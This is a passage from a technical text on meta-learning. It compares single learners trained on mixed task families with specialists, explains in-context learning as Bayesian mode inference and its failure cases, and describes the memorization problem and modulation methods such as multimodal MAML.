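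Specialists are an upper bound on performance only for MAML. The recurrent learner, which takes no gradient steps and was not told which family a task came from, had an error of 0.362 on two families, against 0.433 for the specialists. It also had a lower error than the specialists on three and five families. MAML's difficulty was therefore having to reach every kind of curve from one set of starting parameters, rather than training on a mixture in itself.

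### Reaching hidden goals

Vuorio and colleagues ran a similar comparison in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent was a point moving on a plane, a robot arm with three links, or a four-legged "ant" robot. It had to reach a goal it could not see, and its reward fell as its distance from the goal grew. The goals clustered around two, four or six centres. Both learners used ProMP, a gradient-based method that, like MAML, learns one starting point for the agent's policy. The specialist trained only on goals around one centre. The table gives the average reward per episode, where values closer to zero are better.

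| Agent | Modes | One learner | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 2 | −397 | −109 |
| Point | 4 | −523 | −109 |
| Point | 6 | −330 | −92 |
| Arm | 2 | −12.0 | −4.3 |
| Arm | 4 | −13.8 | −4.3 |
| Arm | 6 | −14.9 | −4.3 |
| Ant | 2 | −761 | −624 |
| Ant | 4 | −953 | −611 |

These gaps overstate how much a shared starting policy hurts performance. A specialist starts with the approximate location of its goal, while the single learner has to search for it, whatever its starting policy. The gap is proportionally smallest for the ant, probably because walking is hard even with a known goal.

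The point's task was easier with six modes than with four. Vuorio and colleagues suggest that intermediate modes help a single policy by making the mixture less disjoint. The layout offers a simpler explanation. The four centres were the corners of a square, about 7.1 from the middle of the plane, whereas the six formed a hexagon 5 from the middle. A policy that hedges by staying near the middle would lose less reward with the hexagon. The specialist's reward also improved with six modes, from −109 to −92. For the arm, the four centres and the six were equally far from the middle, and the single learner did no better with six. The arm's six centres were also closer to one another than its four, which counts against the suggestion about intermediate modes. But the arm's six modes overlapped less than the point's, so the suggestion remains possible, though it has little support.

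### Classifying images

In the image experiments, each mode is a whole dataset. The two-mode mixture combines Omniglot's handwritten characters with miniImageNet's photographs of objects. The three-mode mixture adds FC100, a set of very small photographs, and the five-mode mixture adds photographs of birds and of aircraft. All learners use a network with four convolutional layers.

In *Revisit Multimodal Meta-Learning through the Lens of Multi-Task Learning*, Abdollahzadeh, Malekzadeh and Cheung (2021) repeated the five-class comparisons with the same code. The table shows the accuracy of both sets of runs in percent.

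| Modes | Classes, examples per class | One learner, 2019 | Specialists, 2019 | One learner, 2021 | Specialists, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5, 1 | 66.80 | 66.85 | 65.18 | 66.77 |
| 2 | 5, 5 | 77.79 | 73.07 | 74.18 | 73.07 |
| 2 | 20, 1 | 44.69 | 53.15 | – | – |
| 3 | 5, 1 | 54.55 | 55.90 | 54.40 | 56.01 |
| 3 | 5, 5 | 67.97 | 62.20 | 66.51 | 65.92 |
| 3 | 20, 1 | 28.22 | 39.77 | – | – |
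| 5 | 5, 1 | 44.09 | 45.46 | 47.19 | 48.33 |
| 5 | 5, 5 | 54.41 | 55.92 | 58.13 | 59.20 |
| 5 | 20, 1 | 28.85 | 33.78 | – | – |

The single learner outperformed the specialists only with five examples per class and two or three modes. Vuorio and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the miniImageNet specialist trains on only 64 classes, while the single learner also trains on Omniglot's 4,112. Their scores for each dataset fit this explanation. On two modes with five examples per class, the single learner got 59.35% on miniImageNet against the specialist's 47.67%, and scored slightly lower than the specialist on Omniglot, with 96.24% against 98.48%.

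With 20 classes and one example, the two were nearly level on miniImageNet, at 15.67% and 14.71%. The single learner lost on the characters, where it got 55.36% and the specialist 91.59%. (These scores average 35.5% for the single learner, not the 44.69% in the paper's main results, but it loses by either figure.)

The single learner may perform worse partly because of its inner step size. In five-class tasks, the best step the experimenters found was 0.4 for the character specialist and 0.01 for the photograph specialists. The single learner used 0.05 for everything, which is too small for characters and too large for photographs.

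The single learner's wins also depended on comparison with weak specialists. The miniImageNet specialist reached only 35.91% with one example per class, although Finn and colleagues had reported 48.70% for MAML in that setting. With five examples, Abdollahzadeh and colleagues trained a miniImageNet specialist that reached 60.03%, compared with 47.67% in 2019. Averaging its accuracy with that of the 2019 character specialist gives about 79%, more than the single learner scored in either paper. Mixing tasks can evidently help a learner that would otherwise overfit, but a better-trained specialist may not need that help.

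Mixing similar datasets did less harm. On miniImageNet combined with FC100, two sets of everyday photographs, Abdollahzadeh and colleagues found that one MAML learner slightly beat the specialists with one example (40.53% against 39.27%) and with five (54.11% against 53.51%). A single prototypical network, which compares examples and takes no gradient steps at meta-test, was never more than 1.8 points behind its specialists on any mixture, and was a point ahead on the two photograph sets with five examples. Differences of a point are too small to rely on, since the single MAML learner's score on two modes fell by 3.6 points when the 2021 team ran the same code again.

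### How training on one task changes performance on another

Average accuracy cannot reveal which training tasks help which test tasks. Abdollahzadeh and colleagues measured this directly, with a method they adapted from multi-task learning:

1. Stop training at some iteration and keep the shared parameters $\theta$.
2. Adapt to the support set of a target task $j$ and record the loss on its query set, $\mathcal{L}_j(\theta)$.
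3. Adapt to a source task $i$, compute its query loss, and take one gradient step on the shared parameters.
4. From the changed parameters, adapt to the target task again and record its new query loss.
5. Divide the new loss by the old one, then go back to $\theta$ and try the next source task.

In symbols, the step and the *loss ratio* are

$$\theta_{(i)} = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i(\theta), \qquad \mathrm{LR}_{i \to j} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_j(\theta_{(i)})}{\mathcal{L}_j(\theta)}.$$

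A ratio below 1 means training on task $i$ helped task $j$, and a ratio above 1 indicates negative transfer. If the loss on task $j$ falls from 1.20 to 1.14, the ratio is 0.95. The source task $i$ comes from meta-training and the target task $j$ from meta-test, so the ratio measures the effect on a task the network has not trained on.

They applied this to a prototypical network being trained on miniImageNet and FC100 together, using 300 miniImageNet source tasks and one FC100 target task. They counted a source task as neutral if its effect on the loss was negligible.

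| Training iterations | Helped the target | Neutral | Hurt the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.67% | 0% | 99.33% |
| 10,000 | 11.33% | 16.33% | 72.33% |
| 15,000 | 3.67% | 7.33% | 89.00% |
| 20,000 | 19.33% | 8.67% | 72.00% |

Nearly every source task hurt the target task early in training, and most still did at the end. Abdollahzadeh and colleagues argue that negative transfer arises when tasks compete for a network's limited capacity. A single step may also have changed the network more early in training, since the ratios reached about 2.2 after 5,000 iterations but only about 1.25 after 20,000.

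A source task's content affected whether it helped the target. In one measurement, a source task with animal classes helped the target and one without animals hurt it. But for another target, which contained people and insects, one source task with animals was among the best of the 300 and another was among the worst. The paper attributes that difference to noisy images in the worse task. Even handwritten characters sometimes helped FC100 late in training, and the paper suggests that they act as a regularizer by rewarding simple features.

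These percentages make mixing look worse than the accuracy results do. With five examples per class, the prototypical network trained on both datasets scored 53.66% on FC100, against 52.35% for one trained on FC100 alone. A step on a single task includes all of that task's noise, but over thousands of steps the noise largely cancels while the useful part accumulates. A step on another FC100 task could also raise the loss on a particular target, so the share of harmful steps can't count as evidence against mixing until it is compared with the share for tasks from the target's own dataset.

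### More varied tasks from the same source

The 2019 and 2021 scores come from small networks trained from scratch, and researchers have since tested task variety in other ways. The simplest is to keep the same data but choose training tasks that differ more. *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning* (2022) compared ordinary uniform sampling with methods that seek out dissimilar or difficult tasks. Those methods gave no significant gain and sometimes hurt performance, while repeating a limited set of tasks worked about as well as uniform sampling. *Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning* (2023) reached a similar result on standard image tasks, images from a new domain, mixtures of datasets and sine-wave regression.

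The 64 training classes of miniImageNet can be combined into more than 7.6 million different five-class tasks, but these tasks all use the same 64 classes, so choosing the combinations more carefully adds no new classes.

The choice does matter when it changes how closely the training mix resembles the test tasks, as already seen in *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*. Its learners judged whether a short recording contained an earthquake signal. Favouring dissimilar training tasks lowered their accuracy on simulated signals but raised it on real earthquakes.

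The same study also trained its own specialists, one model from scratch for each test task. The meta-learners usually beat these specialists on the simulated signals. On the real earthquakes, which differed more from the training tasks, they did so only when training data were scarce and the meta-learners had at least five examples per class for adaptation. The specialists did better when training data were plentiful. The advantage of meta-learning over ordinary training followed by fine-tuning also shrank as the networks grew, though even the largest network was small by current standards.

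### Adding new kinds of task

Adding whole new datasets has worked better. In *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to classify images from labelled examples in its input. They trained it on tasks from up to 27 small datasets in nine domains, such as plants, vehicles and satellite images, and tested it on tasks from a tenth domain. Going from 9 datasets to 18 and then 27 improved accuracy in every test domain, though only modestly for microscope images, manufacturing and printed characters.

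More datasets also mean more classes and more images, so the team tried to separate the effects of classes and images by training on three versions of the collection and testing on other benchmarks. Increasing the number of classes per dataset from 20 to as many as several hundred raised accuracy on bird species from 62.2% to 88.9% and on aircraft from 29.3% to 39.7%. Then adding many more images of the same classes raised accuracy by only 1.5 and 1.2 points. The number of classes evidently mattered more than the number of images per class, which is consistent with the overfitting explanation for the weak miniImageNet specialists.

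A model trained on ImageNet, a single collection of 1.28 million photographs, scored 56.7% on satellite images, while one trained on the collection of small datasets scored 78.4%. But the small datasets include satellite images, so the gain may come as much from similarity to the test images as from variety. All versions used a frozen image network already trained on ImageNet, so the varied tasks trained only the part of the model that compares examples. Training on tasks that mixed classes from several datasets worked no better than training on tasks drawn from one dataset at a time.

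Work on tables of data comes closer to the old comparison between one learner and specialists. In *Mitra*, Zhang, Maddix and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on artificial tables and tested them on real ones, with the labelled rows as input. The tables came from six generators, one that builds random networks of cause and effect and five that use decision trees in different ways. Specialists, trained on a single generator, did badly on tables from other generators. On tables from one tree generator, "extra trees", the cause-and-effect specialist had an area under the ROC curve of 0.751, compared with 0.871 for the extra-trees specialist, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

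On real tables, the cause-and-effect specialist was the best of the six, scoring 0.857. A model of the same design trained half on that generator and half on extra trees scored 0.866, and adding a third generator raised the score to 0.870. Training on all six gave 0.868, so going beyond three did not help. The gain from mixing was small but consistent, since adding any one of the five tree generators improved the model's ranking against its rivals. A mixture can beat every specialist here, unlike in the curve experiment, because real tables belong to none of the six families and no specialist fits them exactly.

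In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) varied only the training tasks, keeping the model design, optimizer and computing budget fixed. Their task generator uses five kinds of mechanism, including neural networks, decision trees and time series, and can combine several in one table. It also adds missing values, outliers and differences between the support and query rows. Mechanism variety, realistic flaws and support-query differences each improved accuracy on real tables, and none could replace the others. The gains were largest on irregular data, which suggests that the variety helped by making the training tasks resemble the real ones.

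Variety can also speed up training. In *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (2024), transformers trained from scratch on one kind of in-context task went through long stretches in which the loss hardly fell. Training on several kinds at once shortened these stretches, even though the combined problem looks harder. The paper's explanation is that the tasks share a structure, which models learn faster from varied training. This is the opposite of the early negative transfer in the image experiments, but those measured the effect of one step on one new task, while this study measured the speed of training on a whole mixture.

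In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) meta-learned the update rule by which a reinforcement learning agent learns from experience, rather than a shared starting point. They trained one version of the rule on 57 Atari games and another on 103 environments that included two further families of games. They tested both on games that neither had trained on, and found that the rule improved as the training environments became more numerous, varied and complex. The larger set also provided more experience, so the improvement cannot be attributed to variety alone. The result also concerns agents that train at length with the rule, not learners that adapt from a few examples.

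Another claim that varied tasks help has weaker support. In *Is Meta-Learning Out?*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained on tasks with between 5 and 20 classes. A meta-learner whose output layer adjusts to the number of classes reached 93.27% accuracy on Omniglot, against 92.86% with a fixed output layer and 72.95% for ordinary multi-task training. All three methods used varied tasks, so the comparison shows which one handles them best. Testing whether the variety itself helped would also require a learner trained on tasks with a fixed number of classes.

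### When one learner loses and when it wins

One learner tends to do worse than specialists under these conditions:

- It adapts by a few gradient steps from one start, and the modes need different solutions or very different step sizes, as with sine waves and lines or characters and photographs.
- Each specialist has enough data from its own mode to avoid overfitting.
- The experimenter can supply the true mode, and knowing it saves the learner a search, as with the hidden goals.
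- The test tasks are far from all the training tasks and have enough data of their own to train a model from scratch.

A single learner trained on several kinds of task tends to match or beat specialists when some modes have few classes and others can supply useful features, or when the learner can use the examples it sees to choose a procedure, as the recurrent network did. It also does better when the test tasks fall between the training modes, so that no specialist fits them. New kinds of task help most when they add classes or mechanisms that the test tasks also contain.

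## How a learner works out which kind of task it faces, and where that fails

The recurrent learner that beat the MAML specialists on sine waves and lines had to work out from five noisy points which family each curve came from. The best way to do that is Bayesian inference, which starts from how common each mode is, reweights the modes by how well each fits the support set, and averages their predictions using the new weights. Recurrent networks and transformers trained on many tasks learn to approximate this calculation, so it also predicts many of their failures.

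### Averaging over the modes that fit

Suppose half of all tasks follow the line $y = x$ and half follow the quadratic $y = x^2$. The support set contains the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the learner must predict $y$ at $x = 2$. Both curves pass through both points, so the learner cannot tell from the support set which mode the task belongs to. The line gives 2 and the quadratic gives 4, so the best prediction under squared error is 3, which is wrong by 1 either way. A learner that always answered 2 would be right half the time and wrong by 2 the other half, which doubles the mean squared error from 1 to 2.

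In general, let $\pi_m$ be the share of mode $m$ in meta-training (its *prior* probability), and let $p(S \mid m)$ be the probability that a task from mode $m$ would produce the support set $S$ (the *likelihood*). Bayes' rule turns these into the *posterior* probability of each mode, and the best prediction under squared error is the average over modes:

$$p(m \mid S) = \frac{\pi_m\, p(S \mid m)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, p(S \mid j)}, \qquad \hat{y}(x) = \sum_m p(m \mid S)\; \hat{y}_m(x).$$

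Here $\hat{y}_m(x)$ is the best prediction for a learner that knows the mode. If a mode contains many tasks, as the sine-wave mode does, $p(S \mid m)$ is an average over all of them, and $\hat{y}_m$ is an average of the predictions from those that fit the support set.

The learner now sees a third point, (−1, 1), and every height carries Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5. The quadratic passes through the new point and the line misses it by 2. The likelihood of a miss of size $r$ is proportional to $e^{-r^2/(2 \cdot 0.5^2)}$, so the new point is $e^{8}$, or about 2,981, times as likely under the quadratic as under the line. The first two points are equally likely under both modes, so they cancel out. With equal priors, the posterior probability of the quadratic is above 99.9%, and the prediction at $x = 2$ is 3.999.

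### Why training produces this average

Among the training tasks whose support set is (0, 0) and (1, 1), half have the answer 2 at $x = 2$ and half have the answer 4. The network receives the same input for all of them and can give only one output, so it minimizes the average squared loss by answering 3. For any support set, the fraction of lines among the training tasks that produce it is the posterior probability of the line, so the average answer is already weighted by the posterior and the network only has to fit that average.

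The source of this result for sequence models is Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. They prove it for log loss, where the learner outputs a probability $q(s)$ for a whole sequence $s$ of observations and pays $-\log q(s)$. Averaging the loss over tasks and then over sequences gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{T}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim T}\big[-\log q(s)\big] = -\sum_s P(s) \log q(s), \qquad P(s) = \sum_T p(T)\, P(s \mid T).$$

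The right-hand side is smallest when $q = P$, the mixture of all tasks weighted by their priors. The mixture's prediction for the next item of a sequence is the average of the tasks' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Its predictions therefore adapt to the sequence, even though the prior weights are fixed.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the squared loss in a similar way. One part is the mean squared difference between the network's prediction and the Bayesian one, which better training can reduce. The other is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the support set, which only more support examples can reduce. With two points and equal priors, this second part is 1 at $x = 2$.

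The result describes the best possible predictor, which a real network may not reach. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that the proof holds for every architecture, so it doesn't show whether a particular one can represent or learn that predictor. According to *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025), the network must be expressive enough and training must fully converge. A small network trained with MAML may not be expressive enough, because it has to adapt entirely through a few gradient steps.

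Experiments show that transformers can come very close to Bayesian predictions. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021), transformers trained on artificial datasets sampled from a prior approximated Bayesian predictions for Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks orders of magnitude faster than the usual numerical methods. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured the remaining gap. They built random generators of symbol sequences for which they could calculate the Bayesian prediction, and compared its log loss, in bits per symbol, with a transformer's. In the test closest to mode identification, each sequence came from one of three families of generators, and the transformer was not told which. After four symbols, the loss of a four-layer transformer was 0.005 bits above the Bayesian loss in one run and 0.003 in another.

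Structure was harder to learn when each sequence assigned its symbols to hidden pairs of values in a new way. Two-layer transformers then did no better than a predictor that ignored the pairs, but eight-layer transformers with more training nearly matched the Bayesian predictor. Feder and Urbanke also caution that equal loss does not prove that a network computes posterior probabilities internally. Matching outputs are still enough to predict a learner's mistakes.

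### How quickly the examples identify the mode

Each example in the support set multiplies the evidence, so the posterior probability of a wrong mode tends to fall exponentially. Wakayama and Suzuki prove a version of this for mixtures of regression families. After $k$ examples, the expected squared error exceeds the best worst-case error of a learner that knows the family by at most a constant times

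$$\frac{1 - \pi}{\pi}\, e^{-Dk/2} + (M - 1)\, e^{-Ck}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the prior probability of the true family and $M$ is the number of families. $D$ is the smallest average evidence per example, on a logarithmic scale, against any wrong family. The rate $C$ also depends on how much the evidence varies between examples.

The prior appears only as a multiplier. For a family that makes up one in a thousand tasks, the multiplier is 999, and about $14/D$ further examples offset it, so the number needed depends on how different the families are. In the running example, inputs from a standard normal distribution would each carry 8 units of evidence on average, as much as the point at −1, so two more examples would be enough. If the two families were so alike that $D$ was 0.1, it would take about 140.

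In their experiment, a transformer trained on a mixture of linear and non-linear functions had nearly the same error as the Bayesian predictor for the mixture. After a few examples, its error was also close to that of a Bayesian predictor given the function's family. Noisier labels slowed identification, as the formula implies, because noise reduces $D$.

### Ambiguous support sets

The guarantee is an average over random inputs, so a particular support set can still be uninformative. The line and the quadratic cross at 0 and 1, so more examples at those two inputs would never tell them apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes the general point that when a short prompt fits several families, the best predictor hedges between them and should specialize only once the family is clear.

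The hedged prediction of 3 at $x = 2$ has the lowest squared error on average, but it lies on neither curve, and the user can't tell from a single number that the support set was ambiguous. A learner trained with log loss would output a distribution with half its probability near 2 and half near 4, which makes the ambiguity visible.

A support set is also ambiguous whenever one mode contains another, because everything that fits the simpler mode also fits the more complex one. The posterior can still separate them. Suppose a coin in one mode is always fair, and in the other its chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which includes fair coins. A particular sequence of ten flips with five heads has probability 1/1,024 in the first mode and 1/2,772 in the second, because the second puts more of its probability on lopsided sequences. Seeing that sequence therefore multiplies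 the odds of the simpler mode by 2.7.

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, found that trained transformers prefer the simpler rule when both a simple and a more complex rule fit the data. They used random sequences in which the next symbol depended either on the last symbol alone or on the last three. For new sequences of the first kind, the transformer's predictions matched the frequencies with which symbols had followed the last symbol. For the second kind, they matched the frequencies for the last three. The transformer did not default to the three-symbol rule, even though that rule can describe both kinds. The researchers also gave GPT-4 examples that fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three other bits", and its answers consistently followed the simpler rule.

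### Rare modes

In the earlier example, the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1) favour the quadratic by 2,981 to 1. If lines are 999 times as common as quadratics in meta-training, the posterior odds for the quadratic fall to about 3 to 1, a probability of about 75%. The prediction at $x = 2$ is then 3.5 instead of 4.

If the prior is correct, this caution is the best the learner can do, because about one in four tasks with such a support set is a line. It becomes a mistake when quadratics are more common at meta-test than in meta-training, because the learner still uses the meta-training prior. If lines and quadratics were equally common at meta-test, the correct probability of a quadratic would be above 99.9%.

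Further examples soon remove the effect. A second point at (−1, 1) would raise the probability of the quadratic to 99.99%. Ortega and colleagues show that not knowing the right hypothesis adds at most the negative logarithm of its prior to the total log loss, however long the sequence is. For a prior of one in a thousand, this is about 10 bits.

This assumes that the network has seen enough examples of the rare mode to learn it. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on sinusoids with an average frequency of 1. Frequencies below 0.01 or above 5 came up only about 100 times in a billion training functions. The transformers predicted well at moderately unusual frequencies but broke down at the extremes. An exact Bayesian predictor could still have identified the extreme frequencies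 given more evidence, because every positive frequency had some probability in training.

Examples also cannot always give a learner a prior that it did not acquire in training. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coins whose chance of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They then looked for an opening sequence of flips that would make the network predict as well as possible for a coin whose chance of heads was either 0.2 or 0.8. No sequence of flips can do this, because the posterior from that training distribution always has a single peak, and the target has two. Replacing the flips with freely tuned input vectors improved the predictions but could not make them optimal, whereas adjusting the network's weights could. The loss from using the broader prior is small in this case. In Feder and Urbanke's experiments, a transformer trained on the two coins saved 2.29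 bits over 256 flips compared with one trained on all biases, almost exactly the saving they calculated for the Bayesian predictors.

### Unsupported tasks met with confidence

Suppose the lines and quadratics are equally common again, and the true function is $y = x^3$, which no training task followed. The support set is (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The line passes through all three points, and the quadratic misses the first by 2. The odds are 2,981 to 1 in favour of the line, so the learner gives it a probability above 99.9% and predicts 2 at $x = 2$, where the true value is 8.

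Posterior probabilities compare only the modes included in meta-training, and they always add up to one. A probability of 99.9% for the line therefore means that the line explains the points far better than the quadratic, but it gives no information about functions outside the two modes. Checking the line's fit would not reveal such a function either, since the line fits all three points perfectly.

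More examples can make the learner equally sure of a different wrong answer. If the fourth example is (2, 8), the line misses it by 6, while the quadratic misses it by 4, in addition to its miss of 2 at −1. The evidence now favours the quadratic by $e^{32}$ to 1. At $x = 3$ the learner predicts 9, but the correct answer is 27. A check of the fit would now give a warning, because the quadratic misses one of the points by eight standard deviations.

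Feder and Urbanke measured this kind of error in a transformer trained on sequences in which each symbol stood for a pair of values that changed independently. At test time they scrambled the symbol labels, so the two values the network had learned to read from each symbol no longer changed independently. They had calculated beforehand that a Bayesian predictor limited to the training family would keep losing 2.237 bits per symbol relative to a predictor that knew the source, however long the sequence grew. After 1,024 symbols the transformer was losing 2.309 bits and the exact Bayesian predictor 2.299. Nearly all of the error arose because the test family was missing from training, so a better network trained on the same tasks would not have removed it.

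### Choosing a procedure from the examples

Different modes often require different learning procedures as well as different answers. For example, when the task is linear and the labels are noisy, the best prediction comes from ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty that shrinks the weights toward zero. Zhao gives the right penalty strength as the noise variance divided by the variance of the weights across tasks. If the tasks have two noise levels, the learner has to infer the level from the examples and adjust the penalty to match.

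In experiments in *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023), one transformer performed well on linear regression at two noise levels, and another performed well on both regression and classification. Transformers trained only on regression or only on classification were near-optimal on their own kind of task and worse on the other.

Yadlowsky and colleagues compared a transformer trained on two kinds of task with transformers trained on only one. Each task was a linear function of either all 20 inputs or only 2 of them, and the learner received 16 examples. That is too few to determine 20 weights, but it can be enough to find two if the rest are known to be zero. The transformer trained on both kinds did about as well on each as the one trained only on that kind, whether the mixture was equal or unequal. The single MAML learner did not match specialized learners on sine waves and lines. The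 smallest transformer, with 0.2 million parameters instead of 9.5 million, was worse at selecting between the two kinds.

They then tested the learner on functions between its training families. On functions that used between three and seven inputs, its predictions lay between those of the two specialists. Averaging over two modes would produce the same result, so this doesn't show that the learner has a new procedure for intermediate cases.

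A second test used families that are further apart, lines and sinusoids of a single input. The transformer predicted both well but did not learn to combine them. On a weighted sum of a line and a sinusoid, its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated and erratic when both contributed a lot. The training curves had no noise, so such a sum has zero probability under both families, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, and nothing in training determined what the network should output. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Yadlowsky and colleagues found similar results with noisy labels, where Bayes' rule would still select the closer family.

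### Examples that switch partway through

In all of these cases a single function produces the whole support set. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the function changes partway through. They trained small transformers on linear functions of two inputs, $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and on quadratic ones, $y = (w_1 x_1^2 + w_2 x_2^2)/\sqrt{3}$. Each training sequence used a single function with new random weights. At test, the transformer received up to 20 examples of a linear function, then up to 20 of a quadratic one, and had to predict another value of the quadratic. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of the two counts.

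Without any linear examples, more than two quadratic examples brought the error almost to zero. Adding more linear examples before the switch generally raised the error. Adding quadratic examples after the switch lowered it, but each additional one helped less. When few quadratic examples followed, the first few linear examples caused most of the increase. With very few quadratic examples, though, a small number of linear ones sometimes reduced the error. Rød and colleagues suggest that these linear examples pushed the predictions toward quadratics with small coefficients.

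The order of training also mattered. A transformer trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest after a switch from linear to quadratic functions. One trained on both kinds in random order recovered least, and after it had seen many linear examples, more quadratic ones hardly helped. A third, trained first on linear functions and then on a mixture of both, fell in between. When the test switched from quadratic to linear functions, the first transformer did much worse, which suggests that it had partly forgotten linear functions. Its fast recovery in the other direction may therefore be a side effect of forgetting.

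The Bayesian account explains why earlier examples interfere after a task changes. Suppose that in the running example every input is −1, and the labels come first from the line and later from the quadratic. Each early example adds 8 units of log evidence for the line, and each later one subtracts 8. After ten examples from the line, the learner needs eleven from the quadratic before it favours the right mode. Training did not teach it to give recent examples more weight than old ones, because no training task changed partway through.

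Feder and Urbanke's results agree with this. They changed the rules generating a sequence after 256 symbols. At 1,024 symbols, the loss of a transformer trained only on unchanging sequences was still 0.350 bits per symbol higher than without the change, close to the predicted 0.345. But the account does not explain the effect of training order. The first two transformers of Rød and colleagues trained on the same half-and-half mixture of tasks overall, and an exact Bayesian predictor depends only on that mixture.

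The obvious remedy is to include task switches in training. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) uses sources that change within a sequence, and Genewein and colleagues cite it as a case in which networks reached Bayes-optimal prediction while also having to infer where the changes occurred. Training this way requires the designer to know in advance that changes can occur and roughly how often.

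### When the learner ignores the support set

A learner can also fail to use the support set. Suppose meta-training contains the line $y = x$ only at positive inputs and the quadratic $y = x^2$ only at negative ones. Then a single function, equal to $x$ for positive inputs and $x^2$ for negative ones, solves every training task without the support set. A learner that settled on this function would still predict $x$ on a new task that follows the quadratic at positive inputs.

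In *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) describe the *memorization problem*. Memorization is complete when changing the support set never changes the prediction for any query input. It can occur whenever one function solves all the training tasks, and they call tasks without such a function *mutually exclusive*. Few-shot image benchmarks are usually mutually exclusive by design, because they assign the labels 1 to 5 to the classes at random in each task, so no function of the image alone can predict the label.

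Random labels are not always possible. In one example, the learner predicts a patient's medication from symptoms, with the patient's history as the support set. Shuffling prescriptions among symptoms would destroy the relationship it has to learn. In another, each task is an object, and the learner has to estimate from a picture how far the object has turned from its standard position. With only 50 training objects, a network can memorize all the standard positions and recognize each object in the query picture. It then doesn't need the support set in training, but it has no memorized standard position for a new object.

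In Bayesian terms, the network makes the correct inference for a prior that contains only those 50 objects. The query picture identifies the object, so the posterior is already certain before the network sees the support set. Networks that memorized had lower training error than those that adapted, so training error does not reveal memorization. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) also describes memorization in MAML, where the shared initialization solves every training task by itself and the gradient steps barely change it.

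Their fix limits how much the weights can store. Memorizing 50 standard positions takes more information than learning how to read a position off the support set. Yin and colleagues therefore draw some of the weights from a Gaussian distribution with a learned mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and minimize

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_i + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big),$$

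where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the query loss on task $i$. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the weights is from a standard Gaussian and so how much information about the training tasks they can hold. The penalty applies only to weights that stay fixed during adaptation, which leaves the learner free to take as much as it needs from the support set.

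They tested this on the object pictures and on image benchmarks in which each class kept the same label in every task, so that memorizing was possible.

| Test on new tasks | MAML | MAML with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Object position, mean squared error | 5.39 | 2.26 |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 1 example | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 5 examples | 50.7% | 94.1% |
| miniImageNet, 5 classes, 1 example | 26.3% | 43.6% |
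| miniImageNet, 5 classes, 5 examples | 41.6% | 53.8% |

Guessing would give 5% on Omniglot and 20% on miniImageNet, so plain MAML with one example had learned almost nothing it could use on new classes. The gain on miniImageNet is less impressive given that labeling each query with the label of its nearest support image scored 41.1% and 51.0%. On the object pictures, the penalty reduced the error from 8.48 to 2.89 for a second kind of meta-learner, which summarizes the support set and takes no gradient steps. Ordinary weight decay on all its weights reduced the error only to 6.86.

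The strength $\beta$ needs tuning on tasks held out from training. If it is too small, the network memorizes, and if it is too large, the weights cannot store what all the tasks share. A variant that penalized the network's activations was less reliable and still memorized at some learning rates.

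## Methods that adjust the learner to each kind of task

A learner can infer the kind of task from the support set, as a recurrent network does, and also refine its answer with gradient steps, as MAML does. Several methods estimate the kind of task and use the estimate to change or choose the learner, and most of them then adapt it by gradient descent. They differ in where the estimate comes from and how much of the learner it can change.

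### Scaling and shifting a shared network

Changing a shared network according to an estimate of the task is called *modulation*. The multimodal MAML of Vuorio and colleagues has a task network, which makes the predictions, and a modulation network, which reads the support set and adjusts the task network. Meta-training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of tasks, each with a support set $S$ and a query set $Q$.
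2. Encode the support set as a vector $v = h(S)$.
3. From $v$, compute a scale $\eta_i$ and a shift $\gamma_i$ for every unit $i$ in every layer of the task network.
4. Replace each unit's output $Y_i$ by $\eta_i Y_i + \gamma_i$.
5. Take a few gradient steps on the shared parameters $\theta$ with the loss on $S$, keeping the scales and shifts fixed.
6. Compute the loss on $Q$ and use its gradient to update $\theta$, the encoder $h$ and the layers that produce the scales and shifts.

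At meta-test the learner runs only steps 2 to 5. For curves, the encoder is a recurrent network that reads the five points from left to right. For pictures, the encoder averages features of the support images, which is enough to tell handwriting from photographs.

On five families of curves, the error was 17.3 with the shared parameters alone, 2.17 after modulation and 0.868 after the gradient steps. Modulation found the rough shape of the curve and the gradient steps refined it. The recurrent learner in the table below uses the same encoder, scales and shifts but trained without gradient steps, so comparing the last two columns shows what those steps add.

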